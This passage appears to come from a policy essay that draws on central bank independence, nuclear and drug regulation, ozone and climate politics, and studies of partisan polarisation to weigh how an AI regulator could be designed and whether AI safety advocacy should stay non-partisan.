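The theory predicts that countries with independent central banks will have lower inflation without losing output. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that pattern in 16 rich countries. They compared each country's record from 1955 to 1988 with its central bank's score on an index of independence built from earlier indices. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation, but independence had little relation to growth or unemployment. In the 1970s, when the same oil shocks hit all these countries, prices rose by an average of 4.9 per cent a year in West Germany and 5.0 per cent in Switzerland, which had very independent central banks. Average inflation was 11.4 per cent in New Zealand and 14.1 per cent in Spain, whose central banks were among the least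 independent.

Those inflation figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review for members of Congress that is sceptical of the result. Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams without controlling for other factors. When the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer added controls in 1997, using their countries and their index, the link between independence and inflation was no longer statistically significant. In the same year, though, Campillo and Miron found a large effect in 18 high-income countries after controlling for factors such as political instability and openness to trade.

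The review also found that legal limits on lending to the government predicted low inflation fairly consistently, while rules that shield a bank's governors from politicians added almost nothing. This weakens the case for copying the rules that protect governors for AI, because it suggests that a hard limit on what politicians can ask for matters more than who can dismiss officials.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, questioned whether independence lowers inflation. Banks tend to dislike inflation, and where they have political influence they can protect a central bank that fights it. Posen used an index to estimate their influence in 17 rich countries over four decades, which gave 68 observations. The index combined four features: whether banks could also deal in securities or insurance, whether somebody other than the central bank supervised them, whether the country was federal,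 and how fragmented its party system was. Once Posen controlled for this index, independence no longer predicted inflation, while a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. A related objection is that inflation may stay low because the public opposes it. Germans, whose families had lost their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923, might have had stable prices under any central bank.

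Posen's index is crude, since federalism could affect inflation in ways that have nothing to do with bankers. But his argument raises the question of which lobby would defend a strict AI regulator. The answer isn't obvious, because the companies with the most money and expertise are the ones that would be regulated.

Studying the same country before and after a reform avoids some of these difficulties. In a paper for the European Central Bank, Romelli (2025) studied 155 countries this way between 1972 and 2023. Reforms that increased central bank independence strengthened monetary discipline and credibility, although the larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect. Reforms also worked better in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, likewise find a much larger effect on inflation in the long run than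 in the short run. These studies are better evidence than a scatter diagram, but they don't fully answer Posen, because a change in public mood could produce both the reform and the monetary discipline.

Politicians can also regain control over a legally independent central bank by choosing its governor. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020, using biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists. Stronger legal independence did not bring more independent governors. Where a central bank controlled monetary policy, reforms meant to shield its governor were associated with more political appointments. Inflation was 0.46 points lower for each standard deviation increase in a governor's independence, though Ioannidou and colleagues caution that governments may appoint loyalists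 when inflation is already high. Political pressure also continues after the appointment. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) cite a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that politicians pressured about a tenth of them in an average year, including some with strong legal protection.

The evidence supports a modest version of the theory. Independence probably helps, but slowly, and a government that wants to undermine it can usually do so.

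### A promise to halt a dangerous model

The flood plain example is a closer parallel to AI than the inflation example. Suppose a government announces that it will halt any model that fails a test of whether it helps attackers. Long before release, a developer has to decide how much to spend to make its model pass. Say this safety work costs 1 and a halt would cost the developer 10. If the developer believes the threat, it does the work, and the government doesn't have to halt the model.

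Now suppose the developer skips the work and the unsafe model is ready. Halting it would lose the country 5 in business and military advantage, and releasing it would cause 3 in expected harm. The government allows the release because 3 is less than 5. The developer skipped the work because it could foresee this decision from the start.

An approaching election makes a halt politically harder, since voters will notice a cancelled product but not an attack that didn't happen. A rival's release also makes it harder, because each week of delay loses customers. Rogoff's remedy would be to appoint an official who gives harm twice as much weight as the public does. This official would count the expected harm as 6 and halt the model. Knowing this, developers would do the safety work.

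An insulated regulator could make a promise not to halt safe models more credible, as well as a promise to halt dangerous ones. In a tax example from the Royal Swedish Academy's account of Kydland and Prescott, a government promises to tax savings lightly, then finds it convenient to tax them heavily once people have saved. People who foresee this save nothing. An AI company that has spent billions on a model is similarly exposed to a government that changes the rules afterwards. Such a company would want a predictable authority to prevent events like the June order against Anthropic, which gave 90 minutes' notice.

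But insulation can't remove pressure from abroad. Low inflation benefits a country whatever its neighbours do, whereas halting a dangerous model achieves much less if a foreign company releases an equally dangerous one a month later. Even a regulator with perfect job security would have to take that into account. An AI regulator would also have less chance than a central bank to learn from its mistakes. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year and can correct a mistake at the next meeting, but the worst mistake about an AI model might be irreversible.

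### Drug, nuclear and financial regulators as models

Some economists would extend the central bank's independence to other fields. In 1997 Alan Blinder, who had recently been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in the article *Is Government Too Political?* that the usual reasons for leaving interest rates to experts apply to much else that governments do. Those reasons are that the subject is technical, the effects take years to appear, and the pain comes before the benefit. Blinder thought tax policy had the same features. He suggested that Congress set broad goals and let an independent body design the tax code, which Congress would then accept or reject as a whole. He would leave choices that depend mainly on values to politicians.

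Decisions about dangerous AI models fit Blinder's reasons well. They require technical knowledge, and a safety rule causes delay immediately, while its benefit comes later and may never be seen. But most proposals for an AI regulator have borrowed from agencies other than central banks. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed that an agency like the Food and Drug Administration approve certain algorithms before companies could sell them. Kevin Hassett floated the same idea in the White House nine years later. In 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, by the OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that the most powerful systems would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The same year *The AI Power Paradox*, by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur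 Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a "geotechnology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system.

These agencies have very different powers. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer shows that it is safe and works for a stated purpose. That requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for many purposes that its developer never stated. The International Atomic Energy Agency depends on countries agreeing to inspections, and the Financial Stability Board cannot compel its members to do anything.

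None of the three is insulated the way a central bank is. The president can dismiss the head of the FDA, for example. The closest American parallel is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and keeps inspectors at the plants. By law, its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress could write similar rules for an AI commission, but the Supreme Court has set the Federal Reserve apart from other agencies, so the Fed's protections may be hard to copy.

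The nuclear commission also shows the harm that a cautious regulator might do. Critics blame it for the scarcity of new American reactors since the 1970s, and say that it had a strong incentive to prevent accidents but little reason to care about the coal that utilities burned instead. Rising construction costs and weak demand for electricity explain part of the scarcity. An AI regulator that answered only for disasters would have the same bias. It would have little reason to care about a hospital that had to go without a model it needed to find security holes in its own software.

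### Tucker's conditions

Blinder's reasons are broad enough to justify delegating many decisions. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker thinks a legislature should delegate a task to an insulated agency only if four conditions hold. First, promises about the task would lack credibility without delegation. Second, the legislature can state a goal clear enough to show whether the agency has met it. Third, the public's preferences about that goal have settled. Fourth, the agency would not have to make large choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

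Measuring what AI models can do comes close to meeting these conditions. Hardly anyone opposes accurate measurement in principle, and a measurement alone takes nothing from anybody. Governments also have a credibility problem, because one that has praised a company's new model will be reluctant to publish a bad result. Statistical agencies already face this problem. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, and said without offering evidence that the figures were rigged. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised and investigating accidents are equally suitable for delegation.

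Even measurement involves some political choices. The dispute over borderline liver slides showed that experts' values can affect a result before anyone acts on it. Choosing what to measure is also political. An agency that tests models for help with cyberattacks but not for their effect on wages has a view about which harms matter. The legislature should therefore decide which subjects to test and leave the design of the tests to the agency.

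Deciding how much risk is acceptable does not meet Tucker's conditions. Preferences are far from settled. For example, the two officials put the damage from a harmful release at 99 and at 9. The choice also affects who bears the danger and who benefits. Deciding who gets early access to a powerful model fails the conditions even more clearly, because it gives some people a commercial or military advantage over others.

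The work of applying a standard that a legislature has set lies between these. Stanley Fischer and Guy Debelle, two economists whose work the Congressional Research Service reviews, distinguish a central bank's freedom to choose its goal from its freedom to choose the means. In 17 rich countries, only a measure of the freedom to choose the means consistently predicted low inflation. In Britain, the government sets the goal, an inflation target that is currently 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it.

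An AI law could copy this division, but the legislature would have to specify an acceptable probability of harm as well as the harm itself. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, with its threshold of more than 50 people, does not establish whether a one in a thousand chance of such an event is too high. If Congress does not set an acceptable probability, the agency will have to. This happened with nuclear power in 1986, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Even if that limit is sensible, appointed commissioners chose it rather than elected legislators.

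A probability would also be harder to check than an inflation target. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see whether the central bank has met its target. Nuclear engineers can at least estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Testers have no equally good way to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe caused by AI, and a year without one would be weak evidence that the agency had done its job. Until the estimates improve, an AI agency with a numerical target would be far less accountable than a central bank, though it would have much of the same freedom.

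### The post-politics objection

Some critics object to insulation itself, not just to the choice of tasks. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that politics consists of conflicts that no expert can resolve, and that a healthy democracy lets the two sides fight them out as legitimate opponents. When governments treat such a conflict as a technical matter, Mouffe argues, the conflict continues, but the losing side has nobody to vote for and may turn to a party that attacks the whole system. Writers who share this worry call the condition "post-politics". The British political scientist Colin Hay argues in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) that politicians who give away powers on the grounds that politicians can't be trusted encourage voters to distrust politicians too.

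The formal model is vulnerable to this criticism. It has a single λ, as if everyone cared about output to the same degree, so nobody in it can lose when a strict banker takes over. In a real country, a trade union might want a λ of 0.5 and a bank might want 0.1, so appointing Rogoff's conservative banker would favor the bank over the union. Posen offers evidence that some group does lose when prices are kept stable, since bringing inflation down seems to raise unemployment more in countries with independent central banks. Central banking itself may therefore not fully meet Tucker's condition about distribution.

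An AI agency's decisions would also leave some people worse off, whether its head thought like the official who chose 99 or the one who chose 9. Those people could read that the agency had found the risk "unacceptable" or "acceptable" and never learn that somebody had weighed their interests and decided that other interests mattered more.

Defenders of delegation reply that a legislature sets the agency's mandate and can take it back. Wachtel recounts that Milton Friedman doubted any country had ever had a fully independent central bank, and noted that Parliament could always revoke even a private bank's charter. Legislatures use this power. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) reports that reforms after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in 7. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law offered a milder option by letting the government override the goal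 of stable prices, but only through a public order. The critics' argument applies more strongly to the present arrangement, in which AI companies often set their own thresholds. A displaced worker can petition a legislature to change an agency's mandate, but has no similar way to challenge a company's safety framework.

This reply weakens the original argument. If politicians can easily revoke an agency's independence, developers will expect them to do it just when a halt becomes painful. Referees raised this objection to Rogoff's 1985 article, calling an independent central bank a veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. Rogoff answered that barriers can be useful without being absolute. This seems right for AI. The temptation to let one dangerous model through may last a few weeks, while a real change in what the public wants lasts for years. If revoking the agency's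 independence requires a public procedure that takes several months, the temptation can pass before the procedure ends, and politicians can still act on a lasting change in public opinion.

In the United States, the barrier to changing the agency's mandate may be too high. A determined minority of senators, or a president who likes the agency's decisions, can usually block a change. People who lost out from those decisions would still have the right to overturn them, but could almost never use it.

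## How polarisation affected climate policy, and why ozone policy escaped it

A legislature can delegate a task to an agency only after enough of its members agree on what the task is. In a polarised country they may never agree, or they may agree only until the next election. Scientists identified both the thinning of the ozone layer and the warming of the climate well before most people noticed either. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans together adopted controls to protect the ozone layer, and those controls have lasted for almost four decades. On climate, presidents have repeatedly cancelled their predecessors' rules for much of the past two decades. Some people who work on AI safety treat ozone as a model and climate as a warning about what happens when a cause becomes identified with one party. But ozone was also a much cheaper problem to solve, so we can't tell from this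 comparison alone how much harm the party split did.

### From a 1974 paper to a unanimous Senate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, and researchers had linked its loss to skin cancer in 1971. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes what followed in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Industry campaigned against the theory, and an executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that it was "purely speculative". American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, which took little sacrifice. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate threats to the ozone layer,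 and in 1978 the agency banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential products.

The Reagan administration was sceptical at first. In 1982 members of its negotiating team said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. The American position changed the next year, apparently in part because William Ruckelshaus had taken over the EPA. Then the science became more alarming. A 1985 paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957, and in 1986 an international assessment led by NASA concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. DuPont, which was making progress on substitutes, endorsed an international freeze on emissions.

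Reagan's officials still disagreed about strict controls, which the EPA wanted and the White House budget office resisted. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask the president for an immediate freeze, a cut of at least half and eventually the near-elimination of the chemicals. The president's Council of Economic Advisers settled the argument inside the administration with a study, which found that preventing future skin-cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, on either the EPA's or the industry's estimate.

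Negotiators from more than sixty countries met in Montreal that September and agreed to halve CFC use by the late 1990s. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none on 14 March 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). The debate lasted two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. In his *Statement on Signing the Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (1988), Reagan welcomed the unanimous vote and urged other countries to follow.

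Ozone policy was thoroughly politicised, with an industry campaign, a consumer revolt and a quarrel among the president's own staff, but it never became partisan. In 1990, large majorities of both parties in Congress also wrote the controls into law by amending the Clean Air Act, so a later president could not cancel them by order.

The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* calls the Montreal Protocol a cautionary tale and disputes that it averted a crisis at little cost. The fall in ozone-depleting chemicals is harder to dispute. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of them had dropped by more than 95 per cent, and their concentrations in the atmosphere had been declining since 1994.

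### A climate treaty that neither party wanted

The United States was at first almost as willing to act on climate. In 1992 it became the first industrialised country to ratify the UN's Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set broad aims without binding limits. But in July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, completed that December, set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the 95–0 vote.

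Polarisation can't explain a unanimous vote. Sunstein's explanation is that both treaties looked to American officials like an investment, and only one of them looked like a good one. These are the figures the EPA produced for the Montreal Protocol:

| Effect on the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | US acts alone | All parties comply |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |

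The EPA estimated that the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent on protecting the ozone layer, even if it acted alone. Most of the gain came from preventing skin-cancer deaths, which were forecast to exceed five million by 2165 if nobody acted. The EPA may have had an interest in a favourable result, but Sunstein found no systematic analysis from the time that reached the opposite conclusion. Prominent studies of the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, suggested that the United States would lose money even if every other party kept its promises.

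Each country also has a reason to wait for others to cut emissions. Suppose ten equal countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 100, and each cut produces benefits of 300 that all ten share equally. A country that acts alone pays 100 and gets back 30. If all ten act, each pays 100 and gets back 300. Every country is better off with an agreement than without one, but would gain even more by breaking it while the others comply. A country that halts a dangerous AI model while foreign rivals carry on faces some of the same problem. The United States did not face it with ozone, because the benefits to the country of acting alone exceeded the costs.

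Daniel Magraw, in a response published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that it played down other differences between ozone depletion and climate change and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. Another difficulty is that officials' beliefs about cost come partly from lobbying, so a high perceived cost may be a result of organised opposition as well as a cause of it. Still, in 1997 senators of both parties believed the cost would be high, whatever the source of that belief.

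### How the gap between the parties opened

The split among voters came later, and polls recorded it as it happened. In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), the sociologists McCright and Dunlap analysed ten national Gallup polls, one a year from 2001 to 2010. One question asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The table gives the percentage who said yes in four of those years.

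| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| 2004 | 57.2 | 42.5 | 14.7 |
| 2008 | 75.6 | 42.2 | 33.4 |
| 2010 | 69.7 | 29.0 | 40.7 |

About two-thirds of the widening came from Republicans becoming more doubtful and the rest from Democrats becoming more convinced. The divergence remained after McCright and Dunlap controlled for age, income, education, religiosity and other characteristics.

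The gap between the parties was wider among people with a college degree. Across the decade, 79 per cent of Democrats with a degree thought warming had begun, compared with 59 per cent of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45 and 40 per cent. Only 37 per cent of Republicans who said they understood the subject very well thought warming had begun, compared with 44 per cent of other Republicans. McCright and Dunlap argue that people learn about a disputed issue from politicians and media they already trust, so those who follow it more closely hear more of their own side.

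Politicians seem to have divided before their voters. McCright and Dunlap cite a 2007 *National Journal* poll in which 95 per cent of the Democrats in Congress who replied, but only 13 per cent of the Republicans, considered man-made warming proved beyond reasonable doubt. That gap of 82 points compares with about 24 among voters at the time on Gallup's question. The questions were different and only 72 members answered, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

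This doesn't prove that voters followed. Some sceptical Democrats may have become Republicans, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their mind about the climate. McCright and Dunlap checked and found that the Republican Party's make-up had changed too little to explain the trend. Other environmental problems showed similar party patterns in the Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that Guber (2013) compared in *A Cooling Climate for Change*. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, also link the climate divide to a broader polarisation of American politics.

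Who started the polarisation is disputed. McCright and Dunlap emphasise conservative think tanks, which used money from oil and coal companies to promote a few dissenting scientists from the early 1990s on. American newspapers, which habitually quoted both sides, then gave the dissenters more attention than their scientific standing justified. McCright and Dunlap also acknowledge a less conspiratorial reason for Republican resistance. A treaty limiting emissions means more regulation, weaker property rights and some loss of national sovereignty, and conservatives object to all of these on any subject.

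The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula attribute more of the polarisation to Democrats. In a 2021 study of decades of American news coverage, they found that messages from Democratic politicians were far more common in climate stories than messages from organised sceptics, and they argue that Republican voters reacted against the Democratic messages. On this account, Al Gore's prominence added to the polarisation, even though his main claims were correct. Both explanations could be true, but Merkley and Stecula's is more worrying for advocates of a cause, because it implies that a party can drive the other side away just by speaking up for it.

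### Rules made and unmade

Once the parties had divided, climate bills failed or passed along party lines. In June 2009 the House passed a bill to limit emissions through tradable permits by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American investment in clean energy, with no Republican votes. They used reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the need for 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans used the same procedure in 2025 to cut back many of the act's tax credits, and no Democrats voted in favour.

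Presidents otherwise had to rely on the Clean Air Act. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under that law. In 2009, the EPA under President Obama issued the endangerment finding, a formal determination that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to pollution that threatens public health and welfare. The finding obliged the agency to set vehicle emission standards. Obama's EPA set them, Trump's weakened them in 2020 and Biden's tightened them again.

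Trump's second administration targeted the finding itself. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Trump ordered the EPA to review the finding on his first day back in office, and the agency proposed repealing it in August 2025, received more than 570,000 comments and announced the final rule on 12 February 2026. The rule withdrew the finding for vehicles and abolished every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, as Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* explains. In PBS News's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections*, experts said that rules for power plants and oil and gas facilities could be next.

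The administration maintains that Congress never gave the EPA power over the global climate, which is at least arguable after two decades without a climate statute. Opponents say the repeal is unlawful. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 24 states and a dozen counties and cities sued in March 2026, and 24 state attorneys general also asked the agency to reconsider in April. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that two waves of lawsuits were under way by June.

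The Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty since Kyoto, has had a similar history. The United States joined under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again in January 2026. A carmaker choosing an engine for the next decade, or a utility deciding whether to build a gas plant, faces the credibility problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because it has no reason to believe that current rules will survive a change of president.

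### Cost, substitutes and organised opposition

Ozone policy was easier for several reasons other than party politics. A handful of companies made CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Skin cancer frightened people more than a gradual rise in temperature did. Consumers lost almost nothing, because most Americans could live without spray cans. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered nearly the whole economy, and no oil or coal company could expect to profit from phasing them out the way DuPont might profit from the end of CFCs.

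Substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of earlier regulation. The 1978 aerosol ban had already eliminated much of the American market for CFCs, so American producers had less to lose from further limits and more reason to look for alternatives. European producers, whose governments had mostly relied on voluntary codes, went on defending CFCs for years. Britain opposed strict controls, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had considerable influence over the government's position. Early regulation can sometimes reduce industry opposition to later limits.

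Both issues had authoritative science, so that doesn't explain the difference either. Ozone had NASA-led assessments, and climate has had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since 1988. (Governments have recently set up scientific panels on AI with similar hopes.) The climate panel reached a clear consensus by 2001, the year the party gap began to widen.

The ozone treaty provided the best test of how much polarisation matters. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as powerfully as carbon dioxide. In 2016 countries agreed in Kigali to extend the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. The Senate approved this amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase-out of HFCs* reports. Twenty-one Republicans voted for it, six weeks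 after every Republican senator had voted against the Inflation Reduction Act. Congress had already ordered a domestic phase-down of HFCs in a law that Trump signed in December 2020. American chemical companies made the next generation of coolants and wanted to sell them.

A polarised Senate could still pass a climate measure that was cheap and had industry support, and an expensive one failed in 1997 without any polarisation. This suggests that cost and industry support explain much of the difference between ozone and climate policy, and that party explains less than people often suppose.

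But polarisation did have an effect of its own. The parties did not move closer together when solar and wind power became far cheaper after 2010, as they should have if cost were all that divided them. Polarisation also explains why the rules have kept changing better than it explains why the United States was slow to make any. Vehicle standards, for example, rose and fell with each inauguration even though their cost did not.

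### What polarisation does to lawmaking

Studies of Congress as a whole seem to contradict each other. *Divided We Govern* (1991), by the political scientist David Mayhew, found that divided government, in which one party holds the White House and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress, made hardly any difference to the number of important laws passed. Mayhew identified 267 major laws passed between 1947 and 1990, using newspapers' year-end reviews of each session and the later judgements of policy specialists. Congress passed about 13 in a typical two-year term under unified control and about 12 under divided control.

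Sarah Binder objected that counting laws means little without also counting what people wanted done. She read the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times* to list the issues on the national agenda in each Congress, regardless of the paper's position, and checked how many led to a law. She measures gridlock as the share of issues that did not. It tends to be higher when government is divided, when there are few moderates and when the House and Senate differ. By 2011–12 it had reached about three-quarters of the most prominent issues.

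James Curry and Frances Lee examined who voted for every law passed from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. When a majority party achieved one of its priorities, it usually had the support of most of the minority party in at least one chamber. Parties had become more disciplined but no better at passing their programmes.

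These findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. Mayhew counts major laws, Curry and Lee measure the share of laws passed with support from both parties, and Binder measures gridlock as the share of prominent issues on which Congress passes no law. Suppose one Congress has 20 prominent issues and passes major laws on 12 of them, ten with support from both parties. Decades later, another Congress has 48 prominent issues and again passes major laws on 12, ten with support from both parties. Mayhew's count and Curry and Lee's bipartisan share are unchanged, but Binder's gridlock has risen from 40 to 75 per cent.

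Each measure has a weakness. Most of the period Mayhew studied came before the parties drew far apart, so his result is evidence about divided government more than polarisation. Binder's measure of the agenda depends on the editors of one liberal newspaper. Curry and Lee study only laws that passed, and in a Senate where most bills need 60 votes, a bill that one party strongly opposes usually fails and never enters their data. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill between the parties than it first appears, but good evidence about what a bill needs to pass. As they would expect, the HFC law passed with both parties' support, while the 2009 emissions bill failed.

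### Judging a policy by who backs it

Keeping a cause non-partisan matters a great deal if parties can turn voters against a policy just by taking a position on it. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested whether they can, using students who held strong views about welfare. The students read what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed welfare plan. In one version the plan was more generous than any real American programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and a guaranteed job afterwards. In the other it was harsher than any real one, with $250 a month for at most 18 months. They also read that 95 per cent of House Democrats and only 10 per cent of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. They then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

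| Report the students read | Liberals' rating | Conservatives' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats back the generous plan | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats back the harsh plan | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans back the generous plan | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans back the harsh plan | 2.55 | 4.86 |

On average, their own party's endorsement raised liberals' ratings by 2.3 points and conservatives' by 2.8. The content of the plan had no consistent effect for either group. When Cohen left out the parties in a second study, liberals preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31, so they had understood the difference. The students also denied that party had influenced them. They rated the details of the proposal as a much bigger reason for their opinion than what the typical Democrat or Republican believed.

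Cohen's samples were small, with 31 to 79 students in the main studies described here, and he chose committed partisans. A party that is 95 per cent united also sends an unusually strong signal. Cohen expected the effect to be weaker on subjects like abortion, where people already know what they think and why. AI regulation is much more like the welfare plans in his studies, since most voters have never heard of a given bill and couldn't say whether its provisions were strict.

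In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus gave American adults competing arguments about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who came as children. Earlier participants had rated some of these arguments strong and others weak. Some people were told nothing about the parties' positions, some were told that the parties differed moderately, and others were told that the parties were sharply polarised. The stronger argument generally persuaded people unless they had been told that the parties were polarised. Those people mostly took their party's side even when it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed.

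More recent work suggests that voters respond to arguments even when their party leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 issues. As the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* recounts, more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. Seeing the leader's position moved people towards it, but the opposing argument moved them away from it by about the same amount whether or not they knew where their leader stood. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the result.

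The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tappin and colleagues told people what one leader thought, while Druckman and colleagues told them that whole parties disagreed, which may be a stronger reason to disregard arguments. Druckman and colleagues also set strong arguments against weak ones, which gave participants an excuse to choose the argument that suited their party. Even so, the 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues is the better guide to whether arguments can still persuade people at all, because it covered 24 issues and included an independent check.

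In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that telling people what a policy contained weakened the influence of party, but getting them to think harder did not. The size of the effect varied by issue, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, and some people may use the details only to work out which position suits their group. Cohen's students ignored the policy details even though they had plenty of them.

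### The case for keeping AI safety non-partisan

Many AI safety advocates conclude from this history that they should work with both parties. AI policy is unfamiliar, they argue, so voters will look to their parties for guidance. If one party adopts AI safety, the other will tend to reject it, and it will then be hard to get 60 Senate votes for a safety law or to keep the law in place after the next election. They therefore recommend seeking sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorse, briefing both parties' staff, and avoiding terms from existing political disputes, such as "big tech" or "wokeness". Some also want to establish shared facts early, for example through standard tests and a confidential incident-reporting system like the one pilots use.

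The evidence best supports the part about Congress. Most laws need votes from both parties, and the history of the endangerment finding shows how vulnerable a policy can be when it rests on one party's executive power. But the claim that a partisan cause is lost is too strong. Guns divide the parties at least as bitterly as climate does, yet the Senate passed a modest gun law by 65 votes to 33 in June 2022, a month after a school shooting in Texas. Laws passed by one party can also last. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 when they controlled Congress and the White House, partly because millions of people depended on it for health insurance. A safety rule has no similar group of beneficiaries to defend it, because nobody knows which attack it prevented.

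A common objection to the non-partisan strategy is that issues without partisan conflict get ignored. Party leaders decide what reaches the floor, and they prefer issues that separate them from their opponents, because a bill that both parties mildly like helps neither win an election. Overwhelming public support for AI guardrails had still not produced a federal law on dangerous models by December 2026. Climate activists might add that their largest victory, the Inflation Reduction Act, came from winning over one party completely. Supporters of the strategy can reply that ozone policy had broad support and still got attention, because consumers were angry, a visible hole had appeared over Antarctica and a few officials pushed hard. Advocates of non-partisan AI policy therefore need a source of urgency besides bipartisan support.

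Another objection is that careful language does little to prevent polarisation. Advocates who worked with the Biden administration mostly presented AI safety as a technical matter. The administration put some of their ideas into its 2023 executive order, and that alone may have made many Republicans suspicious of a subject they had previously had no position on. The order's defenders answer that Congress was unlikely to act soon, and that requiring developers to report their safety tests was useful even for the short time before Trump revoked the order. But under the order, a company could report an alarming result and release the model anyway. If the order reduced Republican support for a law that could prevent such releases, it did more harm than good.

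It is hard to say whether the order caused the opposition, because many Republicans dislike regulation whoever proposes it. Their opposition has also been less lasting than their opposition to climate policy. Trump signed an order on testing frontier models in June 2026, and Republicans have sponsored AI security bills with Democrats, so it would have been a mistake for advocates in 2024 to give up on Republican support.

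Advocates less often mention a drawback of staying non-partisan, which is that the easiest way to keep both parties' support is to ask for things so general that nobody objects. If a bill makes developers liable for the damage when a model helps someone attack a hospital, some members of both parties will oppose it, and their reasons may be unrelated to which party proposed it.

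## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

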